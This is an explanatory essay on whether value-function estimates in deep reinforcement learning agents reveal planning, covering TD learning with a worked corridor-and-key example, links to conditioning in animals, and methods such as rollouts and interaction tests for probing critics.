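# Value functions as a test of planning in deep reinforcement learning agents

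## What a value function is and what would count as planning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that bring it reward. Many agents also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come from the agent's present situation. The estimate is a single number that a researcher can read at every step, and it often rises well before any reward arrives. It is unclear whether this early rise is a sign that the agent plans.

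Suppose an agent is trained in a small grid of squares with a key in one corner and a locked door in another. It gets a reward of 1 for opening the door and no reward for anything else. Once the agent opens the door reliably, a researcher freezes the network, lets the agent play, and records the value estimate at each step. The estimate rises as the agent approaches the key. Since picking up the key gives no reward, the rise might mean that the agent has worked out what keys are for and is fetching this one as part of a plan. Whether it does depends on what the value function estimates and on what counts as planning.

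### States, returns and values

A state is the complete situation at one moment, including where the agent, the key and the door are and whether the agent is carrying the key. An observation is whatever part of the state the agent receives, so it omits the key if the key is outside the agent's field of view. At each step the agent takes an action, such as moving one square, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number and may be zero. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π. A policy usually assigns a probability to each action. For example, in some state π might give "step left" a probability of 0.9 and "step right" 0.1.

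The return from a given moment is the sum of all the rewards after it, with later rewards discounted. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1, and each further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ once more. The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, give the standard formula, which is easier to read in two steps. First comes the return from time t:

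$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The value of a state s is then the average return from it under the policy π:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

Here S_t is the state at time t, R_{t+1} and R_{t+2} are the rewards one and two steps later, and 𝔼 is an average over everything that might happen through chance in the environment or the policy.

Suppose that the trained agent in the grid with the door always walks straight to the key and then straight to the door, and that the door opens on the twentieth action from the agent's starting square. The sum then has only one nonzero term. With γ at 0.99, the value of the starting square is 0.99¹⁹, about 0.83, and the value of the square beside the key, with ten actions to go, is 0.99⁹, about 0.91. With γ at 0.9, the same two squares have values of about 0.14 and 0.39, so the value rises much more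 steeply even though the behaviour is the same.

So the rise in value as the agent approaches the key follows from the definition of a value function. Any accurate estimate for this agent has to show that rise, whether it comes from a plan, a lookup table or a network trained on ten million games.

A value depends on the agent's policy π as well as on the environment and the discount γ. If the agent picks up the key and then fails to reach the door half the time, the value beside the key drops by half. If the agent moves at random in a large grid, that value is close to zero, even though the rules of the grid are the same.

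When an agent cannot observe the full state, it has to estimate value from its observations. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) studies agents with memory and defines value as the expected return given the full history of observations so far. Papers often use "value function" for both the exact expected return and a network's estimate of it, which can be wrong.

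The closely related action value, Q(s,a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on.

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,G_t \mid S_t = s,\ A_t = a\,]$$

The state value is the average of the action values, weighted by how likely the policy is to take each action. Beside the key, with ten actions to go and γ at 0.99, picking up the key has an action value of about 0.91. Stepping away adds two actions, one to leave and one to come back, and has an action value of about 0.90. An agent with good estimates of the action values can act well by choosing the action with the highest value, without knowing where each action leads. To choose an action by comparing state values, the agent must also predict which state each action will produce.

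### The actor and the critic

Many deep reinforcement learning agents, including those in the studies most relevant here, have a network with two outputs. The actor gives the policy, and the critic, which is sometimes a separate network, estimates the value.

The critic's job is to help train the actor. In the version that Guez and colleagues use, the parameters θ of the policy move after each action a_t in proportion to

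$$\left(g_t - v_\theta(h_t)\right)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

where h_t is the history of observations, v_θ(h_t) is the critic's estimate and g_t is the return that followed. The gradient on the right is the direction in which to push the parameters to make that action more probable. The bracket on the left decides how far to push, and whether to push that way or the opposite way. If the critic's estimate was 0.8 and the return came to 0.9, the bracket is +0.1 and the action becomes slightly more likely. If the return came to 0.6, the action becomes less likely. Without the subtraction, training would push up every action that happened to come before an opened door, good and bad alike, and the useful signal would take longer to show through the noise.

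In practice g_t is partly an estimate, because the training procedure sums the rewards over a limited number of steps and uses the critic's estimate for the rest. The critic commonly learns in a similar way, by temporal-difference learning, which moves each state's estimate towards the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state.

The critic is used only during training. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent in which one network body feeds two small output layers, a policy head and a value head (the critic). The policy head turns the body's final activations into action probabilities, from which the agent samples its next action. The value head turns the same activations into a value estimate, which nothing uses after training, so removing the value head from the trained network would not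 change how the agent chooses its actions.

The critic affects the agent's behavior only through its earlier estimates, which helped shape the policy during training. The rise in its current estimate near the key therefore doesn't cause the agent to walk there. That estimate is still useful evidence about what the network has learned, particularly where it draws on the same activations as the policy, but it doesn't show how the agent chose its action. Some other designs do use value estimates to choose actions. One is an agent that computes action values and takes the largest, and another is a chess program that searches ahead and estimates the value of the position at the end of each line.

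### Learning with and without a model

In reinforcement learning, a model is anything that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and reward. Model-based methods supply a model, or have the agent learn one, and then compute with it. Bush and colleagues give the example of MuZero, which learns a model and runs a tree search on it, comparing the long-run consequences of different moves before it makes one. Model-free methods have no model and update the policy and value estimates from the rewards the agent receives as it acts. Proximal Policy Optimization, the algorithm used to train the agent that Naderi and colleagues study, is model-free, and so is the actor-critic training described above.

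The label describes what the designers built, but researchers disagree about what a large network ends up computing. Naderi and colleagues argue that a critic can be effective only if it develops an implicit world model. They mean that the network learns the dynamics of its environment as a by-product of estimating return, without being trained to predict what happens next.

That argument does not seem to hold in general. An accurate critic has to respond to whatever changes the return under the agent's usual policy, but it does not have to predict the next observation or the result of an action the agent never takes. In a small grid, a table with the correct value for each state is a perfect critic, yet it contains no model of the dynamics. A table does not work when there are too many states to visit, and there a network that had learned some of the environment's rules would generalise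 better than one that had not. The argument is therefore stronger in large environments, but how much stronger is an empirical question.

### What people mean by planning

In the strictest usage, planning is any computation that takes an explicit model as input and produces a better policy or a choice of action. It can happen in the background, when a program uses simulated experience to improve stored values long before it needs them, or at decision time, when the program works through what might follow from each alternative in the current state and then acts. Under this definition, we can determine whether an agent plans without looking at its value estimates. Reading the code of the agent in the grid is enough to show that it has no model component and therefore does not plan.

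Guez and colleagues think that a definition of this sort may exclude too much. They ask what one should say about a deep network that has learned from examples to imitate a planner, in a difficult domain, with near-perfect fidelity. Its choices show the same foresight as the planner's, and a definition that looks only for explicit look-ahead would still deny that it plans. They propose to judge by behaviour instead, and they name three marks:

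- A planner should generalise with relative ease to new situations. A simple learned function will struggle to cover every possible chess position, whereas a planner can search outward from the position in front of it.
- It should learn from relatively little data, since the rules of chess take less experience to learn than the value of all chess positions.
- It should make good use of extra thinking time, which matters most where a wrong move is irreversible.

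Something other than planning may produce the behavioural marks of planning. A network whose structure happens to suit grids, for example, may generalise well on grids for that reason alone. Bush and colleagues ask whether the family of agents that Guez and colleagues built really plan, or whether their planning-like behaviour comes from "complex learned heuristics".

Bush and colleagues' own characterisation is again based on mechanism, but it does not require an explicit model. They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. An agent plans if it forms such sequences, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. How the network makes the predictions does not matter. They point out that this is close to older definitions. Classical AI treats planning as a search for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal,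 and neuroscientists have defined it as selecting actions by the desirability of their outcomes. Bush and colleagues exclude background planning because they want to know what the agent does when it chooses an action.

In the grid, this would require the network to represent a course of action such as "go to the key, pick it up, go to the door". The network would also have to compute where that course leads, so that a wall across the route counts against it. And if a researcher altered the representation, the agent would have to walk somewhere else. Bush and colleagues looked for all three in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets.

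### The value test

The value test is meant to detect this internal kind of decision-time planning in agents without an explicit model, with much less work than analyzing the network's internals. Preparatory states, such as standing next to the key, bring no reward themselves but make a later reward reachable. The researcher compares the critic's value estimates in these states with its estimates in comparable states that lack this advantage. If the preparatory states get higher values, the researcher counts this as evidence that the agent plans.

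It is weak in that bare form because the arithmetic above guarantees the result for any accurate critic of a competent agent. The closest published version is more discriminating. It uses Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, in which the agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues change one element of the observation, hold everything else fixed, and record how the value estimate changes. If the critic had learned only to associate diamonds with reward, its estimate would rise whenever a diamond came into view, whereas a critic that had learned the rule would respond strongly only when both the diamond and the pickaxe were present.

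That comparison can separate a crude association from something more structured. Naderi and colleagues conclude from it that the critic holds an implicit world model, but this is a weaker claim than that the agent plans. An agent could have the rule about pickaxes in its network and still act from habit, without using the rule to predict and compare the results of different courses of action.

Whether an agent plans or relies on heuristics matters for predicting what it will do outside its training. If the agent in the grid relies on heuristics such as "approach anything that looks like a key", it will do well as long as keys open doors. If the lock changes so that only a lever opens it, the agent may go on collecting keys. An agent that has a model of the new lock and plans with it could stop at once. The difference also matters for the safety of systems trained by reinforcement learning,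 because a system that plans towards a goal can find routes to it that nobody saw in training, and its past behaviour alone may give no warning of them. An agent could also have something like a model for one part of its world and use rules of thumb for the rest.

The main alternative to planning as an explanation for a high value beside the key is a cached value, which training has stored in the network and the critic outputs without computing any consequences at the time. A critic could cache a value for a combination, such as a diamond in view with an iron pickaxe in hand, just as well as for a single object. A cached value can be identical to one computed afresh by tracing the steps to the reward.

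## How states before a reward gain value without planning

A state that has never brought a reward itself can gain a high value during training, because TD learning sets each state's value partly from the value of the next state. Value therefore spreads backward from the reward, and in a small enough environment a reader can trace the whole process by hand.

An agent starts at the left end of a corridor. A key lies two steps to its right, and a locked door stands three steps beyond the key, at the end of the corridor. Opening the door gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which is one run from start to finish. No other action gives a reward. For now, the agent follows a fixed policy: it walks to the key, picks it up, walks to the door and opens it, which takes seven actions. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

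### The Bellman equation

In the formula for the return, every term after the first contains at least one factor of γ. Taking out that factor leaves the return from the next step:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

Now average both sides over everything that might happen from state s under the policy π. The left side becomes the value of s. On the right, the average of the later return is the average value of whichever state comes next, since a state's value is by definition the average return from it. The result is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

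$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\pi}(S_{t+1}) \mid S_t = s\,]$$

With the averages written out, it reads

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,[\,r + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\,]$$

where p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to next state s′ and reward r.

Nothing in the corridor happens by chance, so each sum has only one term. When the agent is at the door with the key, the value is 1. One step earlier it is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and one step before that it is 0.81. A state with k actions to go, counting the one that opens the door, has a value of 0.9^(k−1). On the key's square, before the agent picks up the key, five actions remain, so the value is 0.9⁴, or about 0.656.

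The equation contains π, so a different policy gives different values in the same corridor. Suppose that on the key's square the agent picks up the key with probability 0.1 at each step and otherwise stands still. The value V of that square then satisfies V = 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.729 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, which gives 0.345. The agent still opens the door in every episode, but waiting reduces the value by nearly half. If it walked past the key nine times in ten and never came back, the value would be 0.066.

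Although the Bellman equation refers to the next state, an agent can arrive at the values it defines without thinking ahead or knowing the probabilities p. Someone who knew all the probabilities could use the equation to compute the same values without taking a step in the corridor.

### The one-step update

One-step TD learning replaces the average in the Bellman equation with the one transition that actually occurred. The agent acts, receives a reward, arrives in the next state, and then adjusts the stored value of the state it has just left:

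$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\,[\,R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)\,]$$

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far each update moves the estimate, and the quantity in brackets is the TD error. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* stresses that the method learns from raw experience, without a model of the environment. The method also relies on the current estimate of the next state's value, which may still be wrong. The update happens after the agent reaches the next state, so the agent doesn't have to predict that state.

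Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, explains the idea with a weather forecast. If a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, a temporal-difference (TD) method raises the forecasts made on days like Monday without waiting to see whether it rains on Saturday. Sutton identifies Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program as the earliest well-known use of such a method.

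In the corridor, every stored value starts at 0 and α is 1, so each update completely replaces the old value. The columns below show the number of actions remaining. At 5, the agent is on the key's square; at 4, it has just picked up the key; and at 1, it is at the door.

| After episode | 7 (start) | 6 | 5 (on the key's square) | 4 (key in hand) | 3 | 2 | 1 (at the door) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
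| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.590 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.531 | 0.590 | 0.656 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the first episode, the agent updates six states before it has seen any reward, and their values all stay at 0. Only the episode's last update changes a value. In the second episode, the agent reaches the door, which now has a stored value of 1, and updates the state before it to 0.9. The key's square reaches its correct value in the fifth episode. With α at 0.5, the square's value also first rises above 0 in the fifth episode, but only to 0.02. It reaches about 0.41 after ten episodes and 0.62 after fifteen.

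The fifth episode also shows how an agent can learn to fetch a key without planning. Picking up the key gives no reward, but it moves the agent from a state with a stored value of 0 to one with a stored value of 0.729. The TD error is 0.9 × 0.729 − 0, or +0.656. An actor-critic agent that trains its actor on this error becomes more likely to pick up the key, just as it would if the key itself had given a reward of 0.656.

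### Faster routes back from the reward

Monte Carlo regression waits until the episode ends and moves each state's value towards the return that actually followed. With α at 1, it fills in the whole corridor correctly after one episode. Multi-step methods fall in between. They add up n real rewards and then use the stored value of the state reached after n steps:

$$R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1} R_{t+n} + \gamma^{n} V(S_{t+n})$$

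With n = 3, the first episode gives value to the last three states, the second gives value to three more, including the key's square, and the third extends value back to the start. Sutton's TD(λ) methods use a continuous parameter, λ, to control how far back updates reach. Each new change in prediction also adjusts earlier predictions, with a weight of λ^k for a prediction made k steps before. At λ = 0, only the latest prediction changes.

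How many episodes value takes to reach the key therefore depends on the training method, and a quick rise in the key's value is no better evidence of planning than a slow one.

Monte Carlo and TD can assign different values to the same state when experience is limited. Sutton imagines a board-game position that long experience has shown to lose 90% of the time. A player reaches a new position, moves from there into the bad one, and happens to win. Monte Carlo gives the new position full credit for the win because the only game that included it was won. TD, more sensibly, rates it poorly because it led to a position that usually loses.

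Temporal-difference (TD) learning may look like reasoning about where positions lead, and in at least one case the two produce the same values. *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks* (Penedones, Vincent and colleagues, 2018) cites a textbook result that TD with a table, trained repeatedly on a fixed batch of experience, converges to the correct values for the model that best fits the batch. Estimating every transition probability from the data and then solving the Bellman equation would give the same values. So a researcher can't tell from even a perfect set of values whether the agent ever had a model.

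### A lookup table passes the simple test

Suppose a researcher applies the value test to the finished table. The stored value for the key's square is 0.656. The value for the same square in an episode with no key is 0, because the agent never opens the door. The preparatory state has the higher value, so the table passes.

Yet the table contains no model of the corridor. If someone changed the lock, the entry for the key's square would stay at 0.656 until the agent had walked the corridor several more times, and revaluation tests use this delay.

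### Second-order conditioning

Psychologists met a similar problem long before reinforcement learning was a field. The review *Higher-Order Conditioning and Dopamine* traces second-order conditioning to Pavlov. In this procedure, an animal first learns that a tone comes before food. The experimenter then pairs a light with the tone, without food, and the animal comes to respond to the light as well. One of Pavlov's dogs, already trained to salivate at the sound of a metronome, began to salivate at the sight of a black square after ten trials, although food had never followed the square.

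Prével and Krebs (2021) show in *Higher-Order Conditioning With Simultaneous and Backward Conditioned Stimulus* how the TD update produces this. When the tone follows the light, the reward is zero but the tone already has value, so the error, γV(tone) − V(light), is positive and the light gains value. The same step carried value from the door back towards the key. If the food never returns, the tone loses its value, so the light's value should eventually fall too.

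Reversing the two phases changes the prediction. In sensory preconditioning the animal sees the light followed by the tone before either means anything, and only afterwards learns that the tone predicts food. The TD update gives the light nothing, because both values were zero when the two appeared together. Animals respond to the light anyway. One explanation is that they stored the fact that the light leads to the tone and later combined it with what they had learned about the tone:

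$$V(\text{light}) = V(\text{tone}) \times p(\text{tone} \mid \text{light})$$

Sensory preconditioning requires a small model of which events follow which. Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017), in *Preconditioned cues have no value*, tested whether rats would work to produce a cue for its own sake, which is a common sign that the cue has acquired value. The rats worked for cues from second-order conditioning but not for a preconditioned cue. So an animal can apparently respond to a cue because of what the cue predicts, without storing any value for the cue itself.

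Prével and Krebs think cached and model-based learning probably coexist in animals, which makes it risky to infer one mechanism from a response that either could produce. They review experiments in which the tone sounded at the same time as the food, or after it. The tone then produced little response, as TD learning predicts, but a light that later preceded the tone produced a substantial response. They think the animals had learned the timing of events and used it to work out when food was due. They concede that the formula above cannot explain the result, because it multiplies by the tone's own low value.

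### What a high value does show

A high value in a preparatory state is still informative, as long as the estimate is accurate. If the critic assigns 0.656 to the key's square when the key is there and 0 when it is not, then the critic's input must indicate whether the key is there. The policy must also have tended to go on from there to the reward. If the agent had ignored keys, training would not lead the critic to assign the key's square a high value, however useful the key was.

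Both findings may be new to a researcher. They concern what the agent can detect and what it usually does next, and they also hold for the corridor agent, whose policy is a fixed script.

### Why a low value is hard to interpret

A low value on the key's square doesn't show that the agent lacks foresight, since the agent may not use the key. Even if the agent has an excellent model of locks, an accurate critic will give the key a value near zero if the policy doesn't use that model. Such low values are common early in training, when the policy is close to random.

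The critic's observation may also omit the relevant fact. Suppose the corridor agent picks up the key in half its episodes and walks past it in the rest, and each episode ends at the first try at the door. If the observation does not include what the agent is carrying, it is the same at the door with or without the key, so a table indexed by observation has one entry for both cases. With a small learning rate, that entry settles near 0.5. Putting a key in the agent's inventory would then not change the critic's estimate. An agent with memory could avoid this problem by tracking whether it had picked up the key. The Crafter agent that Naderi and colleagues study has no memory, but its observation does include its inventory, so their test is fair in that respect.

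Discounting can also reduce the value of a distant reward to almost zero. The number of extra steps of delay that halves a reward's value, called its half-life, is ln(1/2) / ln(γ).

| Discount factor γ | Half-life in steps | Present value of a reward of 1 on the 100th action | Present value of a reward of 1 on the 1,000th action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 0.00003 | effectively 0 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
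| 0.999 | 693 | 0.91 | 0.37 |

Naderi and colleagues use a γ of 0.99 in their calculations, and the median episode in their evaluation data lasted 632 steps. At that discount, a reward of 1 on the last step of such an episode is worth about 0.002 at the start. By contrast, the agent immediately gets a reward of 0.1 for each point of health it regains. A critic would therefore be correct to give almost no value to the first preparations for such a distant reward, and we could not tell from its low estimate whether the agent could trace the steps in between.

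Raising γ makes distant rewards contribute more to a state's value, but it also shrinks the differences between nearby states. In the corridor with γ at 0.999, the start is worth 0.994 and the key's square 0.996. Ordinary estimation error could easily hide that 0.002 difference.

Several of these causes can produce the same value. With γ back at 0.9, a value of 0.33 on the key's square could mean that the agent takes the shortest route but succeeds only half the time, or that it always succeeds but takes between eleven and twelve actions instead of five. A researcher has to watch what the agent does to tell which.

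### New layouts

So far the agent has walked the same corridor every time. A lookup table depends on this repetition because each entry holds the value of only one state. Crafter generates a new map for every episode, and each visible square can have one of 18 textures. Ten squares alone could in principle have about 3.6 trillion combinations of textures, while the agent that Naderi and colleagues test had trained for only 10 billion steps. If its critic gives sensible values on new maps, the critic cannot be relying on a separate stored value for each state.

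A neural network can do better because its states share parameters. For a network with weights w, the TD update that Penedones and colleagues give multiplies the same TD error, written δ_t here, by a gradient:

$$\mathbf{w} \leftarrow \mathbf{w} + \alpha\,\delta_t\,\nabla_{\mathbf{w}} V_{\mathbf{w}}(S_t)$$

Here V_w(S_t) is the network's estimate for the state the agent has just left. The gradient spreads the correction over the weights, so learning about one state also changes the estimates for others, including some the agent has never visited. Errors can spread in the same way, so TD with a network may not converge to the true values, although TD with a table does.

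What the network learns this way can be a general rule that involves no planning. Imagine training it on thousands of corridors of different lengths. If the key is d₁ steps away and the door is d₂ steps beyond the key, the correct value before the pickup is

$$V = \gamma^{\,d_1 + d_2 + 1}$$

A network that has learned to approximate this formula can accurately estimate values in a corridor it has never seen. For a key four steps away and a door six steps beyond it, the formula gives 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31. The calculation adds the two distances and applies a power, without simulating steps along the corridor or comparing courses of action. The network is trained with the same TD update that filled in the table.

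A simple formula is enough to produce accurate values in an open corridor, but not in a maze, where distances have to follow the walls. A critic that was accurate in unfamiliar mazes might have to trace paths from square to square, which would be closer to search. Accurate values on new layouts are therefore stronger evidence of something like planning when no simple rule could have produced them. Even then, the critic would be estimating the return from the agent's usual behaviour, and the actor might not use any of that computation.

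## How to measure value at different distances from a reward

To find out how far ahead of a reward the critic's estimate rises, a researcher first freezes the network at a saved copy, called a checkpoint. More training during the measurement would change the policy, and the correct values with it. Naderi and colleagues trained their Crafter agent for 100 billion steps but measured it at a checkpoint from 10 billion, when further training had begun to bring smaller gains. The researcher then runs the frozen agent in new episodes and records the observation, action, reward and value estimate at each step.

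### Lining up the curves

Raw value curves from different episodes are hard to compare. Suppose the estimate jumps whenever the key comes into view, which happens at step 20 of one episode and step 60 of another. Averaging hundreds of such curves by step number turns the jumps into a gentle slope. The researcher therefore aligns the curves at the step where the key comes into view before averaging them, then does the same for picking up the key and for the reward.

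A large jump in value doesn't necessarily mean that the key is worth a lot. An accurate estimate already accounts for what is likely to happen next, so it changes sharply only when the outcome was uncertain. For the corridor agent, which always picks up the key, the pickup raises the value only from 0.656 to 0.729, because the reward is one step closer. If the agent picked up the key only half the time, and otherwise never opened the door, the pickup would raise the value from 0.328 to 0.729, even though the key would be no more useful.

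Next, the researcher plots the estimate against the number of actions left before the reward. For a single reward that the agent always reaches, the plot is a straight line when the value axis is logarithmic, because each extra action multiplies the value by γ. A risk of dying makes the line steeper. If the agent has a 5% chance of dying at each action and γ is 0.9, each extra action multiplies the value by 0.855.

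This plot can mislead because it leaves out failed episodes, which have no number of actions left before the reward. Suppose the agent gets from the key's square to the door in half its episodes. The correct value at the key's square is 0.328, but the average return from there in the plotted episodes is 0.656, so an accurate critic would seem to underestimate by half. Aligning the curves on the moment the agent first sees the key avoids this, as long as the failed episodes stay in the average.

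### Comparing the estimates with real returns

The critic's curve may also be wrong. To check it, the researcher saves the simulator's state at some step, lets the frozen agent play on from there many times, and averages the discounted returns. These continuations, called rollouts, need fresh random numbers, or they will all be identical. An agent with memory has to start each rollout with the memory it had at the saved step.

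The number of rollouts needed depends on how much the returns vary. For the agent that succeeds half the time, each return from the key's square is either 0.656 or 0, which gives a standard deviation of 0.328. Dividing this by the square root of the number of rollouts gives the standard error of the average, which is about 0.03 for 100 rollouts and 0.01 for 1,000.

This comparison is best made separately at each distance. A critic that is 0.1 too high twenty steps from the reward and 0.1 too low right beside it can have an average error of zero. Its curve would still be too flat, and a reader who saw only the curve might mistake the high early values for evidence of foresight.

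### Separating the tool from the distance

Even a perfectly accurate curve doesn't show which features of the observation the estimate depends on. In the corridor, every step towards the key is also a step towards the door. A critic that used only the distance to the door could produce the same curve as one that also used the key. So could a critic that used only the time since the start of the episode, because the agent always takes the same route. Putting the key and the door in opposite directions helps a little, because the agent then has to walk away from the door to fetch the key. But each step towards the key still reduces the number of actions left before the reward.

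The remedy is to edit the observation. The researcher takes one recorded state and makes four versions of it: one with neither the tool nor its target, one with the tool only, one with the target only, and one with both. Everything else stays the same, including the agent's position. The interaction effect is then

$$I = V(\text{both}) - V(\text{target only}) - V(\text{tool only}) + V(\text{neither})$$

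This is what the tool adds to the value when the target is present, minus what it adds when the target is absent. Here are two invented critics:

| | Neither | Tool only | Target only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Critic B | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.95 |

Adding the tool raises critic A's value estimate by 0.2 whether or not the target is there, so critic A might just be summing separate values for objects that look useful. Adding the tool raises critic B's estimate by 0.9 when the target is there and lowers it by 0.05 when the target is not, which shows that the value critic B gives the tool depends on the target.

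Both critics give the highest value to the state with both elements, so both would pass a test that checked only for this. The expected ordering that Naderi and colleagues use for the diamond and the iron pickaxe is such a test. Reporting the interaction as well would rule out critic A.

Interactions can also be negative. If either of two keys opens a door, the value might be 0 with no key and 0.6 with one key or both. The interaction is then −0.6, because the second key adds nothing once the agent has the first.

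A critic can show a positive interaction without any rule linking tools to targets. Suppose it doubles its estimate when a tool is present and multiplies it by 2.5 when a target is present, whatever else is there. Starting from 0.2, the values are 0.2 with neither, 0.4 with the tool, 0.5 with the target and 1.0 with both, so the interaction is 0.3. One check is to load the four edited states into the simulator and compute the interaction from rollouts. If the real returns give 0.95 and the critic gives 0.3, the critic has captured only part of the dependence.

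To test a critic at different distances, the researcher has to repeat the edit at different numbers of steps from the reward. Naderi and colleagues used diamond states from immediately before the agent collected the diamond, and they note that this does not test reachability from farther away. If γ is 0.99 and the agent reliably gets a reward of 1, but only when it has the tool, the correct interaction is 1 with one action to go, 0.91 with ten and 0.61 with fifty. A critic whose interaction dropped to zero at ten actions would have learned only about the end of the task. If the agent has no memory, the test works only within the distance the agent can see.

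### Choosing the edits

When the researcher removes an object, whatever replaces it may have a value of its own. Naderi and colleagues replaced every visible diamond with stone, which blocks the agent's way as a diamond does. But the agent can mine stone, so, as they point out, it is "not a completely neutral replacement". The interaction formula partly corrects for this. The filler appears in the tool-only and neither versions, which have opposite signs in the formula, so any value it adds equally to both cancels out. It doesn't cancel if the filler is more useful with the tool than without it. Repeating the test with another filler, such as grass, would show how much the choice matters.

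The tool's side effects can cancel in the same way. A pickaxe might lower the value estimate because agents usually have one late in an episode, when few rewards are left. If the drop is the same with and without the target, it does not affect the interaction.

Naderi and colleagues excluded states in which the agent could easily undo the edit. For example, removing a pickaxe matters little if the agent is carrying the materials to make another.

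Edits can also produce observations that could never occur in the game. For example, if a researcher adds a key to the agent's inventory but leaves the same key on the floor, the network gets an input it never received in training, and its output may be arbitrary. Edits that the game could have produced are safer. If the agent has memory, editing a single observation may contradict what the memory holds from earlier steps, so the researcher has to replay the episode with the edit made from the start.

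### Chance levels and training seeds

If a critic's outputs were random, it would give the version with both elements the highest value a quarter of the time and rank all four versions correctly one time in 24. A success rate of 30% would therefore be close to chance for identifying the top version, but far above chance for ranking all four.

Random outputs are an easy baseline to beat, though, since critic A would score 100% on the looser criterion. A more demanding baseline is to make the same edits with an item that doesn't help with the target, such as a sword instead of a pickaxe. Testing an untrained network with the same architecture can also show how often the right order appears without learning.

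Naderi and colleagues estimate their uncertainty by bootstrapping. They resample episodes with replacement thousands of times and recompute the result each time. For the diamond, they use one state from each episode, which is sensible because states from the same episode resemble each other. The resulting intervals are narrow, but every episode comes from one policy trained with a single random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in training. Another seed might have produced a critic that behaves differently, and they could not detect this by collecting more episodes from the same network.

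The sample size for a claim about what a training method tends to produce is the number of separately trained networks. If positive and negative interactions were equally likely by chance, the probability that five networks would all have a positive interaction would be 1 in 32.

### When the reward is due

As in the corridor, a delay and a risk of failure can lower a value by the same amount. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent is carrying the key. With three actions to go to a door that always opens, its value is 0.81. At a faulty door that opens 81% of the time, with the episode ending after one try, its value is also 0.81. The difference appears only when we split the value by time:

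| State | 1st action | 2nd action | 3rd action | Later | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three actions from a reliable door | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| At a door that opens 81% of the time | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, train networks to output a row like this directly. Their method, Temporal Reward Decomposition, replaces the single value with N + 1 numbers, one for each of the next N rewards and one for everything after them:

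$$\mathbf{v}^{\pi}(s) = \begin{pmatrix} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R_{t+1} \mid S_t = s] \\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\gamma R_{t+2} \mid S_t = s] \\ \vdots \\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\gamma^{N-1} R_{t+N} \mid S_t = s] \\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{n=N+1}^{\infty} \gamma^{n-1} R_{t+n} \mid S_t = s\right] \end{pmatrix}$$

The elements add up to the ordinary value and are trained with a form of TD learning. The first element is trained towards the reward received, the second towards γ times the first element of the next state's row, the third towards γ times the second, and so on. The last element is trained towards γ times the sum of the next state's last two elements.

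Towers and colleagues tested an action-value version on agents that play Atari games. They used existing agents to help train new ones, first on 1 million steps of stored experience and then on 4 million steps of play. Training took about seven hours on one graphics processor and ran about 10% slower than for ordinary agents. In three games, the new agents scored slightly higher than the existing ones, for example 399 against 387 in Breakout. In Space Invaders, the predicted rewards came about every eight or nine steps, with sharp peaks for the nearest rewards and wider peaks for later ones.

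They also found that the sum of the predictions was close to the original agent's action values. But errors in the individual predictions can cancel out in the sum, so this does not establish that the timings are accurate. The decomposition also describes the new agent, which may differ from the original agent it learned from.

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, leave the policy alone and train separate predictors for it. These predictors can estimate the timing of any outcome o, such as a reward or an event. For an action a in state s, the expected outcome h steps later is

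$$O_h^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,o(S_h, A_h, S_{h+1}) \mid S_0 = s,\ A_0 = a\,]$$

When o is the reward, the discounted sum gives back the action value:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h O_h^{\pi}(s,a)$$

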